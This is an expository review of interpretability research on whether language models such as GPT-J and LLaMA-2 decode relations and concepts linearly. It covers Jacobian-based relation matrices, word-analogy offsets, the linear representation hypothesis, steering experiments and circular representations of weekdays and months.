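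Vectors in GPT-J have 4,096 coordinates, so an offset has 4,096 numbers and a matrix has about 16.8 million. If the vectors of up to 4,096 subjects are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, some matrix maps them exactly to any objects you choose, even random ones. A good fit to the pairs used to find W is therefore very weak evidence that the relation is linear.

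### Getting the matrix from the model's derivatives

In 2001, Paccanaro and Hinton proposed representing each relation as a matrix, a method they called linear relational embedding (LRE). Their version had no constant term, which later researchers added. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) asked whether language models behave as if they use such matrices, even though nobody trained them to.

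Given "Miles Davis plays the", GPT-J predicts *trumpet*. Let s be the residual stream vector at the last token of *Miles Davis* after a middle layer, and let o be the final vector from which the model predicts the next token. The computation between them is a function F, so o = F(s). F is highly non-linear, but a straight line can approximate a smooth curve near any point.

With a single number, suppose F(s) = s². At s = 3, the value is 9 and the slope is 6, so the approximation is 9 + 6(s − 3). At s = 3.1 it gives 9.6, when the true value is 9.61, but at s = 5 it gives 21 instead of 25. With thousands of coordinates, the slope becomes a matrix J, called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j says how fast coordinate i of the output changes as coordinate j of the input changes. Near a known subject s₀,

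F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + [F(s₀) − Js₀],

which has the form Ws + b. Hernandez and colleagues calculated J and the part in square brackets for eight subjects, each time using the other seven pairs as examples in the prompt. Averaging the results gave W and b for the relation.

They then multiplied W by a number β (2.25 for GPT-J) because W underestimated how much the output changes from one subject to another. For four relations they checked, the actual change was 2.5 to 4.3 times what W predicted. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) explain why the underestimate matters in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, using a slightly different version of the formula. Its prediction is the average output for the eight examples plus β times an adjustment for the new subject. If β is too small, the prediction stays close to the average and nearly every subject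 gets the same answer.

The method never adjusts W's millions of entries to match the right answers, so the objection that a matrix this large could fit anything applies much less to it. The main choices left to tune are β and the layer that supplies s.

### Which of the 47 relations pass?

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations covering facts, common sense, word forms and social biases. They used two measures, both limited to questions that the model answered correctly:

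- **Faithfulness** is how often βWs + b gives the same top token as the full model, for new subjects and with the whole vocabulary available.
- **Causality** tests whether W can be used in reverse to change the model's answer. To change *trumpet* to *guitar*, they took the output o′ for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and added W⁻¹(o′ − o) to the vector for Miles Davis. The edit succeeded if *guitar* became the model's top answer. In practice they used an approximate inverse, because an exact one amplifies noise.

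These are some of the results for GPT-J:

| Relation | Possible answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 95% | 97% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Adjective to opposite | 95 | 69% | 86% |
| City to country | 21 | 44% | 89% |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
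| Company to CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% |

Faithfulness was above 60% for 22 of the 46 relations with published scores, or 48%. Six of those 22 have only two or three possible answers, such as the gender that the model associates with an occupation, so a constant guess would often be right. Without those six, 16 of 40 relations scored above 60%. Setting β to zero gives every subject the same answer and lowers average faithfulness from 59% at the chosen β to 17%, so most of the score depends on the subject.

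Average causality was higher, at 81%. One likely reason is that b cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so an LRE with a poor constant can still produce a good edit. Hernandez and colleagues also chose the layer and the form of the inverse to maximise causality for each relation. Even so, the edits did change the model's answers, and for the relations plotted in the paper, the edits worked about as well as replacing Miles Davis's vector with Cat Stevens's.

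A pure translation, the comparison most relevant to the parallelogram, adds the average of o − s over the examples. It was less faithful than the LRE in all four groups of relations. A matrix fitted by linear regression to the same eight pairs was also less faithful than the LRE, as expected when fitting 16.8 million numbers to so few examples. The Jacobian provides far more information per example because it measures how the output responds to a change in any direction.

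The failure of a translation from s to o doesn't rule out the vector addition that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found for capitals in GPT2-Medium. Their update acted in late layers, on a vector at the last position that already represented the country. A translation from s to o has to cover all the computation from a middle layer at one position to the final layer at another, and the last part of that computation could still be addition.

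Linear maps failed most clearly on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. GPT-J correctly named dozens of CEOs, but no linear method reproduced more than 6% of those answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model cannot encode so many possible names linearly at a single layer.

### Word forms without the constant

Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, applied the Jacobian method to BATS and tested the LRE's linear term, Ws, without the offset, as in Paccanaro and Hinton's original proposal. For 14 relations between word forms in GPT-J, Ws alone was 90% faithful, compared with 95% for the full affine map. For the other relations, Ws alone was 40% faithful and the full map was 61% faithful.

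Hernandez and colleagues had concluded from the poor results of translation and of decoding s directly that both the matrix and the constant were necessary. Neither method tests the matrix without the constant. Most of their relations were also factual, and Xia and Kalita agree that the constant helps with those.

Adding a vector without a matrix failed on word forms, even though English inflections have the most consistent offsets in static embeddings. This is likely because *student* and *students* are close together in a static embedding, whereas here the rule has to turn a middle-layer vector for *student* into a final vector that predicts *students*. Those two vectors need not be similar.

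The constant b mattered most for the relation between things and their colours. In tests of Llama-7b in several languages, Ws alone scored 19%, s + b scored 45%, and the full affine map, Ws + b, scored 70%. No exact offset exists for this relation, but b can push the model towards colours in general, which may often be enough because there are so few common colours. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, Ws alone scored 56% and the affine map 68%, so the matrix accounted for most of the score.

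### Can a matrix fit anything?

The 47 matrices for GPT-J contain about 788 million numbers. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) found that most of these numbers are redundant. They trained a small network to generate all the matrices. It shrinks the subject's vector to a short list of numbers, combines them with weights that depend on the relation, and expands the result to full size. Networks with fewer than a million parameters outperformed the Jacobian method's matrices, which had a mean faithfulness of 41%.

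That 41% is well below the 59% that Hernandez and colleagues reported for the same model and relations, but Christ and colleagues compared the output with the true answer instead of the model's own prediction. They also trained their compact networks on true answers, which the Jacobian method doesn't do. The comparison therefore shows that small matrices are sufficient, but not that GPT-J itself uses them.

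The compact networks averaged 42% accuracy on new word pairs from a larger set of 79 relations, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common answer. They beat that guess on 49 relations, tied on 8 and did worse on 22. This modest result shows how much a matrix's score on its training pairs can overstate how well it works on new ones.

Christ and colleagues got more encouraging results from two controls with random vectors. When they replaced the subject and object vectors with random ones, small networks could not memorise the training pairs, so a compressed matrix can't fit arbitrary data. When they instead randomised the relation vectors, in a test on arithmetic such as "number plus 6", the network memorised its training pairs perfectly but did much worse on new ones.

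Christ and colleagues also applied each relation's matrix to the subjects of every other relation. Most unrelated combinations failed, but the matrices for the genders associated with occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics were nearly interchangeable, at around 65%. The matrix for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, probably because *big* and *biggest* begin the same way. They conclude that the matrices extract general properties, such as gender or country, rather than specific relations. This seriously qualifies the view that W is the model's representation of a relation.

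Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, allow even more flexibility by using two matrices. A relation counts as linear if

Ls + Ro = 0

for related pairs but not for unrelated ones. With R set to minus the identity, this becomes o = Ls. They extended BATS to at least 100 pairs per relation and measured how far the related pairs were from zero, while requiring every unrelated pair to stay at a squared distance of at least 1:

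| Average error | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Derived words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts about the world | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Word meanings | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The lists of derived words average 125 pairs, most of them one-to-one, and GloVe vectors have 300 coordinates. The subjects' vectors are therefore probably linearly independent, in which case some matrix L sends each subject exactly to its partner. Such a matrix would exist even if the partners were shuffled. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues report no results for shuffled or held-out pairs, so the zeros don't show whether the embeddings represent these relations.

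Some of the errors for facts and meanings are also unavoidable. Suppose the list pairs India with both Hindi and English, and Britain with only English. If Ls + Ro is zero for those three pairs, then R × Hindi must equal R × English, so the sum is also zero for Britain and Hindi, which is not a listed pair. This is true whatever vectors the words have. The contrast between word forms and meanings may therefore be due more to which relations are one-to-one than to how the models represent them.

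A trained probe can be much smaller than a full matrix if there are few possible answers. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) asked models for the tense of a sentence and tested whether the probabilities they gave to *past*, *present* and *future* could be predicted linearly from their vector for the sentence alone. With three answers and 4,096 coordinates, this takes only 12,291 numbers. The predicted probabilities were very close to the real ones in Llama 3.1, with a divergence of about 0.02 (zero is a perfect match). In Gemma 2 the divergence was about 0.23.

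This definition is stricter than faithfulness because the probabilities must match, not just the top answer. But it is also easier to satisfy in one way, because the probe chooses among only a few answers and Valer and colleagues train it directly. They found linear structure that the Jacobian method missed, so a failed LRE doesn't prove that no linear map exists. They also check for trivial success, since a constant reproduces the probabilities perfectly if the model gives the same ones for every sentence.

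Hernandez and colleagues had earlier found that rephrasing the question about capitals barely changed faithfulness, which stayed between 84% and 87%, but Valer and colleagues found that the effects of rephrasing varied. Some of Valer and colleagues' paraphrases also changed the permitted answers, for example from *Yes* and *No* to *True* and *False*, which alters the task more than rewording a question whose answer is still *Paris*.

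### Why are some facts linear and others not?

A relation may be more likely to be a linear map when a model has read about its facts often. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the subjects and objects of 25 factual relations appeared together in the training text of three models. Average co-occurrence had a correlation of 0.82 with causality, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object frequency.

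Average causality exceeded 90% above about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, relations that passed the threshold early in training already had good LREs at that stage. Similarly, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that analogies in static embeddings work best for pairs that often occur together.

The evidence is correlational because nobody changed the training text to make a rare relation common. Frequency also doesn't fully explain how models recall facts. When given examples, OLMo-7B named the constellations of stars with 84% accuracy, even though a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. Causality for that relation was 44%, so the model had evidently learned the facts without forming a good LRE.

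Rohweder and colleagues look for the explanation in the subject's vector. They built an "entity lens", which uses Jacobians from the neutral prompt "is known for" and contains no information about any particular relation. For each subject, they measured how highly the lens ranked the model's answer to the relation's own prompt. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with LRE faithfulness. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out each type of subject in turn, and controlling for how many subjects share an answer did not weaken it.

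On this account, France's capital is easy to decode because Paris is already prominent in the model's vector for France, whereas people are usually not known for who their father is. This fits the frequency result, since an object that often appears with a subject is likely to become prominent in the subject's vector, and it also fits the idea of matrices as property extractors. Although the lens doesn't use the relation, the relation still affects the score because it determines which answer the lens has to rank.

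The exceptions show that faithfulness depends heavily on the number of possible answers. The LRE did better than the lens predicted on the gender of names, which has only two possible answers, and worse on CEOs and parents. For universities, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, and both studies score only the first token, so a faithful LRE for that relation may not identify the university. Rohweder and colleagues also chose the layer and β using the same subjects they scored, so their faithfulness figures are probably somewhat too high.

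Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, show how a model could store facts so that a matrix can extract them. In their theoretical construction, a subject's vector is a stack of blocks, one for each relation, and each block encodes one answer. A small feedforward network selects the block for the relation in the question. If the relation is fixed, extracting its block is a linear map whose matrix has ones for that block and zeros for the rest. Choosing which block to extract is the non-linear step, which could be why a single relation can look linear inside a very non-linear model.

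The vectors also don't need many dimensions. The number needed grows with the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects, so doubling the subjects adds only a fixed amount per relation. Small transformers trained on invented facts learned a similar arrangement, with subject vectors close to sums of answer vectors. When Ravfogel and colleagues froze the feedforward network and gave the subjects suitable new vectors, it answered questions about new facts.

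Every subject in those experiments had a different answer for each relation, much as companies have different CEOs. A large set of possible answers therefore doesn't by itself prevent this kind of storage, which counts against Hernandez and colleagues' explanation for the CEO failure. But the small transformers were trained directly on every relation and on nothing else, whereas GPT-J's training data may have included a particular CEO's name only a few times.

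## How did word analogies shape the idea that features are directions?

A matrix or a function vector represents one relation or task. Many researchers who study the internals of neural networks claim, more broadly, that networks represent high-level concepts, such as gender, sentiment or truthfulness, as directions in activation space, the space of a network's internal vectors. This claim is called the linear representation hypothesis.

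Lee and colleagues trace the phrase's popularity to a 2022 paper by researchers mostly at the AI company Anthropic. They found only five papers on Google Scholar that had used the phrase by the end of 2022, then 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Many of the recent papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method, rather than testing it.

### King and queen as precedent

In that 2022 paper, *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues call a representation linear if the network's vector is a sum

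x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where Wᵢ is the direction for feature i and xᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. The directions need not be at right angles. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. In one toy network, five features that were each absent 90% of the time fitted into two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

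"Toy Models of Superposition" lists five kinds of finding that motivated the view that features are directions, and word analogies come first. It also gives a theoretical argument. Most layers start by taking dot products, so a neuron can pick up a feature from the previous layer in one step if the feature lies along a direction.

Elhage and colleagues wrote the analogy as an equation, king − man + woman = queen, then cited Levy and Goldberg with "but see", because that work had solved many of the same analogies with plain word counts. Three years later, *Superscopes* (2025) gave a similar list of evidence, described the equation as an identity that holds, and cited what is presumably the same work with "see also", as further evidence rather than a caution. The equation is also not an identity, since in Linzen's tests the word nearest to B − A + C was nearly always C.

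### A definition based on word pairs

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gave analogies a more exact role by defining a concept through pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as *man*:*woman* and *king*:*queen* for gender.

Their definition concerns the output vectors that a language model uses to score possible next words. If h is the final vector for the text so far, a word's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. If A and B are the output vectors of a pair, the concept has an output direction r when every pair satisfies

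B − A = α r, with α > 0.

The number α can differ from pair to pair, so the offsets must be parallel but needn't be equally long.

Parallel offsets have a useful consequence:

log [P(B) / P(A)] = h · (B − A) = α (h · r).

The number h · r shows whether the model favors *king* or *queen*, and also whether it favors *man* or *woman*. Researchers often look for such a direction by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's vectors. Park and colleagues point out that a trained probe can pick up accidental associations. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for either language or gender could partly detect the other. A direction taken from well-matched word pairs avoids this problem.

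A concept can also have an input direction, defined by pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Call this direction q. It must satisfy

q · r(gender) > 0 and q · r(French) = 0.

Adding q to h then makes *queen* more likely relative to *king* without changing how likely *king* is relative to *roi*, the French word for king. Changing a model's output by adding a vector is called steering. The second condition applies only to concepts that can vary independently. Gender and English-or-French can, because *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* all exist, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian can't.

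### Why the ordinary dot product may be the wrong one

The model's predictions depend only on dot products between h and the output vectors. Distorting all the output vectors and applying the matching correction to every h therefore leaves the predictions exactly the same, but it changes the angles between the output vectors.

Suppose the output direction for gender is (1, 0), the one for French is (0, 1), and h is (2, 3). The dot products with h are 2 and 3. If we add each output vector's second coordinate to its first, and subtract h's first coordinate from its second, the directions become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and h becomes (2, 1). The dot products are still 2 and 3, so the model's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either version, even though the cosine between gender and French has risen from 0 to 0.71.

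This matters for analogy tests because word2vec's predictions also depend only on dot products between two sets of vectors. Exactly parallel offsets stay parallel under any such distortion, but the cosine between roughly parallel offsets can rise or fall. The average cosine of about 0.3 for inflections therefore depends on the particular vectors that training found, and other vectors that give the same predictions could have a different average.

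Park and colleagues propose a replacement, which they call the causal inner product. It should make independent concepts perpendicular. Under some assumptions, one formula that does so is

⟨g, g′⟩ = g · (Cov⁻¹ g′),

where Cov is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary, a table of how much each pair of coordinates varies together. Its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the vocabulary is widely spread. In the example, if the original coordinates were uncorrelated and equally spread, the formula would restore the right angle. The main assumption is that knowing whether a randomly chosen vocabulary word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumptions don't single out one formula, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they had no principle for choosing among the candidates.

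With this inner product, a concept's input and output directions are the same. In the original coordinates, the input direction q equals Cov⁻¹ r, where r is the output direction, so researchers can compute a steering vector from word pairs without finding perfectly matched texts.

### What the tests on LLaMA-2 establish

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. Twenty-two came from BATS, four were translations between languages, and one was the difference between common and uncommon synonyms. For each word pair, they averaged the offsets of the concept's other pairs and measured how far the pair's own offset extended in the direction of that average. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the offsets of true pairs extended much further than those of random word pairs. The exception was the relation between things and their parts, which also did badly in static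 embeddings.

Random pairs are too easy a baseline, though. As with 3CosAvg, shuffling the pairs wouldn't change the average offset. The average distance that the offsets extend along it would also stay the same, apart from a small correction for leaving out the pair being tested. Matching every country with the wrong capital would therefore have given almost the same average result. The test shows that countries and capitals differ in a consistent direction, but it can't show that France and Paris differ in the same way as Poland and Warsaw. A comparison with shuffled pairs would test that. One of the 26 successes was the relation between things and their colours, which can't have an exact offset.

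Two other experiments are harder to dismiss. In the first, the direction from French to Spanish words separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the gender direction did not. In the second, the prompt was "Long live the", and adding a small amount of the gender direction changed the most likely next word in the whole vocabulary from *king* to *queen*. Adding more pushed *king* out of the top five.

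The steering result is causal, but it reveals less about the model's computation than Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick's transplanted updates did. Park and colleagues changed h just before the model scores the next word. No later layers can use or ignore the concept, so the outcome follows directly from the vectors' geometry.

The evidence that independent concepts are perpendicular is even weaker. Most pairs of the 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under the new inner product, with exceptions among related concepts such as verb forms. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this geometry appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Lee and colleagues explain that this happens because random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular, and rescaling by the covariance can produce the same effect in random vectors.

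Word pairs also limit which concepts the definition can cover. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that truthfulness has no particular word pair, and that one pair can represent several concepts. For example, *mother*:*baby* represents both care and parenthood. A later paper by Park and others, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the definition to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. It represents each of these concepts with its own vector instead of an offset between two words.

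### How next-word prediction could produce directions

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) asked why training would create such directions. In their model of language, each word is a combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a text fixes some of them and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next word could be *king* or *queen*.

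One route to parallel offsets resembles the ratio argument for static embeddings. Suppose the odds of a female word over the matching male word are the same in every text that leaves gender open. Then for every such text,

h · (queen − king) = h · (woman − man).

The two offsets must therefore be equal, except for any component perpendicular to all of those texts' vectors. The condition holds if the concepts are independent, but Jiang and colleagues concede that it is restrictive. For example, gender may be unspecified both in texts about nurses and in texts about soldiers, but the odds of female versus male may differ between them.

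Their second route doesn't need equal odds. It uses texts that settle the concept:

1. Suppose "He is the" rules out *queen* completely. The correct probability is zero, which the exponential formula can approach but never reach.
2. Training therefore keeps lengthening the offset *queen* − *king* to push the probability closer to zero.
3. As it grows, the offset turns towards the direction that best separates the texts that require male words from those that require female ones.
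4. The same texts act on *woman* − *man*, so it turns towards the same direction.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine between the offsets approaches 1 in a simplified version of this problem with two fixed text vectors. If the text vectors are trained too, and start out perpendicular and equally long, the input direction also lines up with the output direction. This could explain why ordinary dot products often work in practice even though the predictions don't require them to. The argument doesn't imply that the offsets are equally long.

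In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between offsets for the same concept was at least 0.97, even though the concepts influenced each other at random. Real text is less tidy because few texts rule a word out completely ("He is the" can be followed by "queen's brother") and many words have no value for gender. In LLaMA-2, Jiang and colleagues compared the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same passages with the directions from Park and colleagues' word pairs. The difference matched related concepts better than unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. This result is encouraging rather than the strong validation they take it to be, since the theory predicts cosines near 1, not just a better match for related concepts.

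### Four claims under one name

The phrase "features are directions" can mean at least four things, and word analogies bear on them very differently:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What word analogies contributed |
|---|---|---|
| One can read a concept off along a direction | A probe that works on new examples | Indirect support, since parallel offsets make such a probe more likely |
| Adding a direction changes behaviour | An intervention in a working model | None, since a static embedding has no behaviour |
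| All pairs of a relation share one offset | True pairs that are more parallel than shuffled pairs and equally long | Partial support for a shared direction, mainly in inflections |
| Every feature is a direction | A survey of a network's features without exceptions | None |

A successful probe doesn't show that offsets are even close to parallel, and equal offsets don't guarantee that a probe will work. If *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen* were at 0, 1, 5 and 6 on a line, the offsets from *man* to *woman* and from *king* to *queen* would both be 1, but no single cut-off would separate the women from the men. A successful probe also doesn't show that the rest of the network uses the information it finds.

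Most current work concerns the first two claims. Researchers often look for directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large collection. Lee and colleagues describe a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening it made the model write about the bridge. This is good evidence for steering, but it doesn't test the parallelogram model because it doesn't involve subtracting one word's vector from another's.

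Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, returned to the third claim and searched for parallelograms among sparse-autoencoder features. They found clearer parallelograms after removing distracting directions such as word length. Length could interfere as spelling did in Feucht and colleagues' study. *Actress* is two letters longer than *actor*, but *wife* is three letters shorter than *husband*, so the offsets for these pairs would differ along a word-length direction even if they matched along a gender direction.

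However, removing directions also makes parallel offsets more likely by chance. If only one direction is left, every offset is either parallel or opposite to every other. The fair comparison is with shuffled pairs put through the same procedure.

### Weekdays on a circle

The best-known counterexample to the claim that every feature is a direction comes from Engels and colleagues (2024). According to a survey by Lee and colleagues, Engels's team found that GPT2-small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. Other studies in the survey found that models represent numbers in addition problems as spirals, and that a recurrent network stored a token's position in concentric layers.

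A circle is still compatible with some of the weaker claims. If seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. Along the direction from the centre to Wednesday, Wednesday scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62, so a cut-off at 0.8 separates Wednesday from all the other days. But the circle does not fit the idea that each day is a separate ingredient that can be present in any amount, because half of Monday plus half of Thursday is a point near the centre, where no day stands out.

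Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the features are the circle's two coordinates rather than the days. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. But defending the hypothesis this way makes it much harder to refute.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether the curve affects what a model does. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the internal vectors for all questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. They then replaced the model's vector with points along two paths from one day to another, one following the curve and the other following the straight line used in ordinary steering.

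Along the curve, the model's answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day near the midpoint. The same happened with months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages, though letters and ages lie on open curves instead of circles. Wurgaft and colleagues also compared distances between the model's vectors with distances between its output probabilities, measured along a similar curve:

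| Correlation with distances between outputs | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The experiment shows that adding part of an offset may not produce part of the change. It doesn't show that straight-line steering fails to reach its target, since both paths start and end at the same points. Classic analogies could not have revealed the problem with partial offsets, because pairs like *man* and *woman*, or *walk* and *walked*, give a concept only two values, and two points always lie on a straight line.

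Zhang and McCoy observe that a plain sum of concept vectors also loses order, since the sequences 2 1 7 and 2 7 1 have the same sum. Adding a separate feature for every number in every position would fix this, but doing the same for words and grammatical roles would require an enormous number of features. Their filler-role formula avoids this problem, and they show that it can produce both linear probes and additive analogies.

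### Is it a testable hypothesis?

Lee and colleagues argue that the strong version of the idea, that all features are directions, is testable and is refuted by features that form circles. They argue that no counterexample can refute the weak version, that some features are directions, because its defenders can always reply that the failed feature wasn't one of the "some".

They propose that a claim should specify a model, a place in the model, a feature, a set of inputs and an acceptable level of error. It should also specify whether the model uses the feature or the feature can merely be decoded linearly. They illustrate why the choice of feature matters with a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at identifying whether a square held a black or a white piece, but reached 99% accuracy at identifying whether the piece belonged to the player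 about to move or to the opponent.

This proposal is a clear improvement, and it makes clear why some common arguments are weak. The theorems of Park and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues apply only to a model's last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Citing the theorems therefore doesn't justify using a probe in the middle of a network. The proposal also doesn't require pairs to share an offset, so a feature could pass both parts of the test in a model that has no parallelograms.

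*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) suggests a different repair. It concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. The distorted vectors for gender and French show why this difference matters. If two sets of vectors count as the same whenever they give the same predictions, we can meaningfully claim that offsets are parallel, but not that two vectors have a cosine of 0.3.

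### Controls from the analogy tests

Researchers who test for directions face many of the problems that made the early analogy scores misleading, and some of the same remedies work:

- **Compare with a rule that ignores the concept.** If 95% of the test sentences are in English, a probe that always answers "English" is 95% accurate. This is the counterpart of checking how often the nearest neighbour of C is already the right answer.
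- **Shuffle the labels or pairs.** Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Guo and others that compared embeddings of attributes such as gender, age and occupation with randomly permuted ones. The real embeddings fitted a linear pattern better than the permuted ones did.
- **Check what the probe could learn by itself.** Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks for this purpose in 2019. A flexible probe that also does well on a control task may have learned the answers instead of finding them in the network.
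- **Leave every answer available.** A steering test that only compares *king* with *queen* could miss that an unrelated word has become more likely than either, as happened between Wurgaft and colleagues' weekdays.
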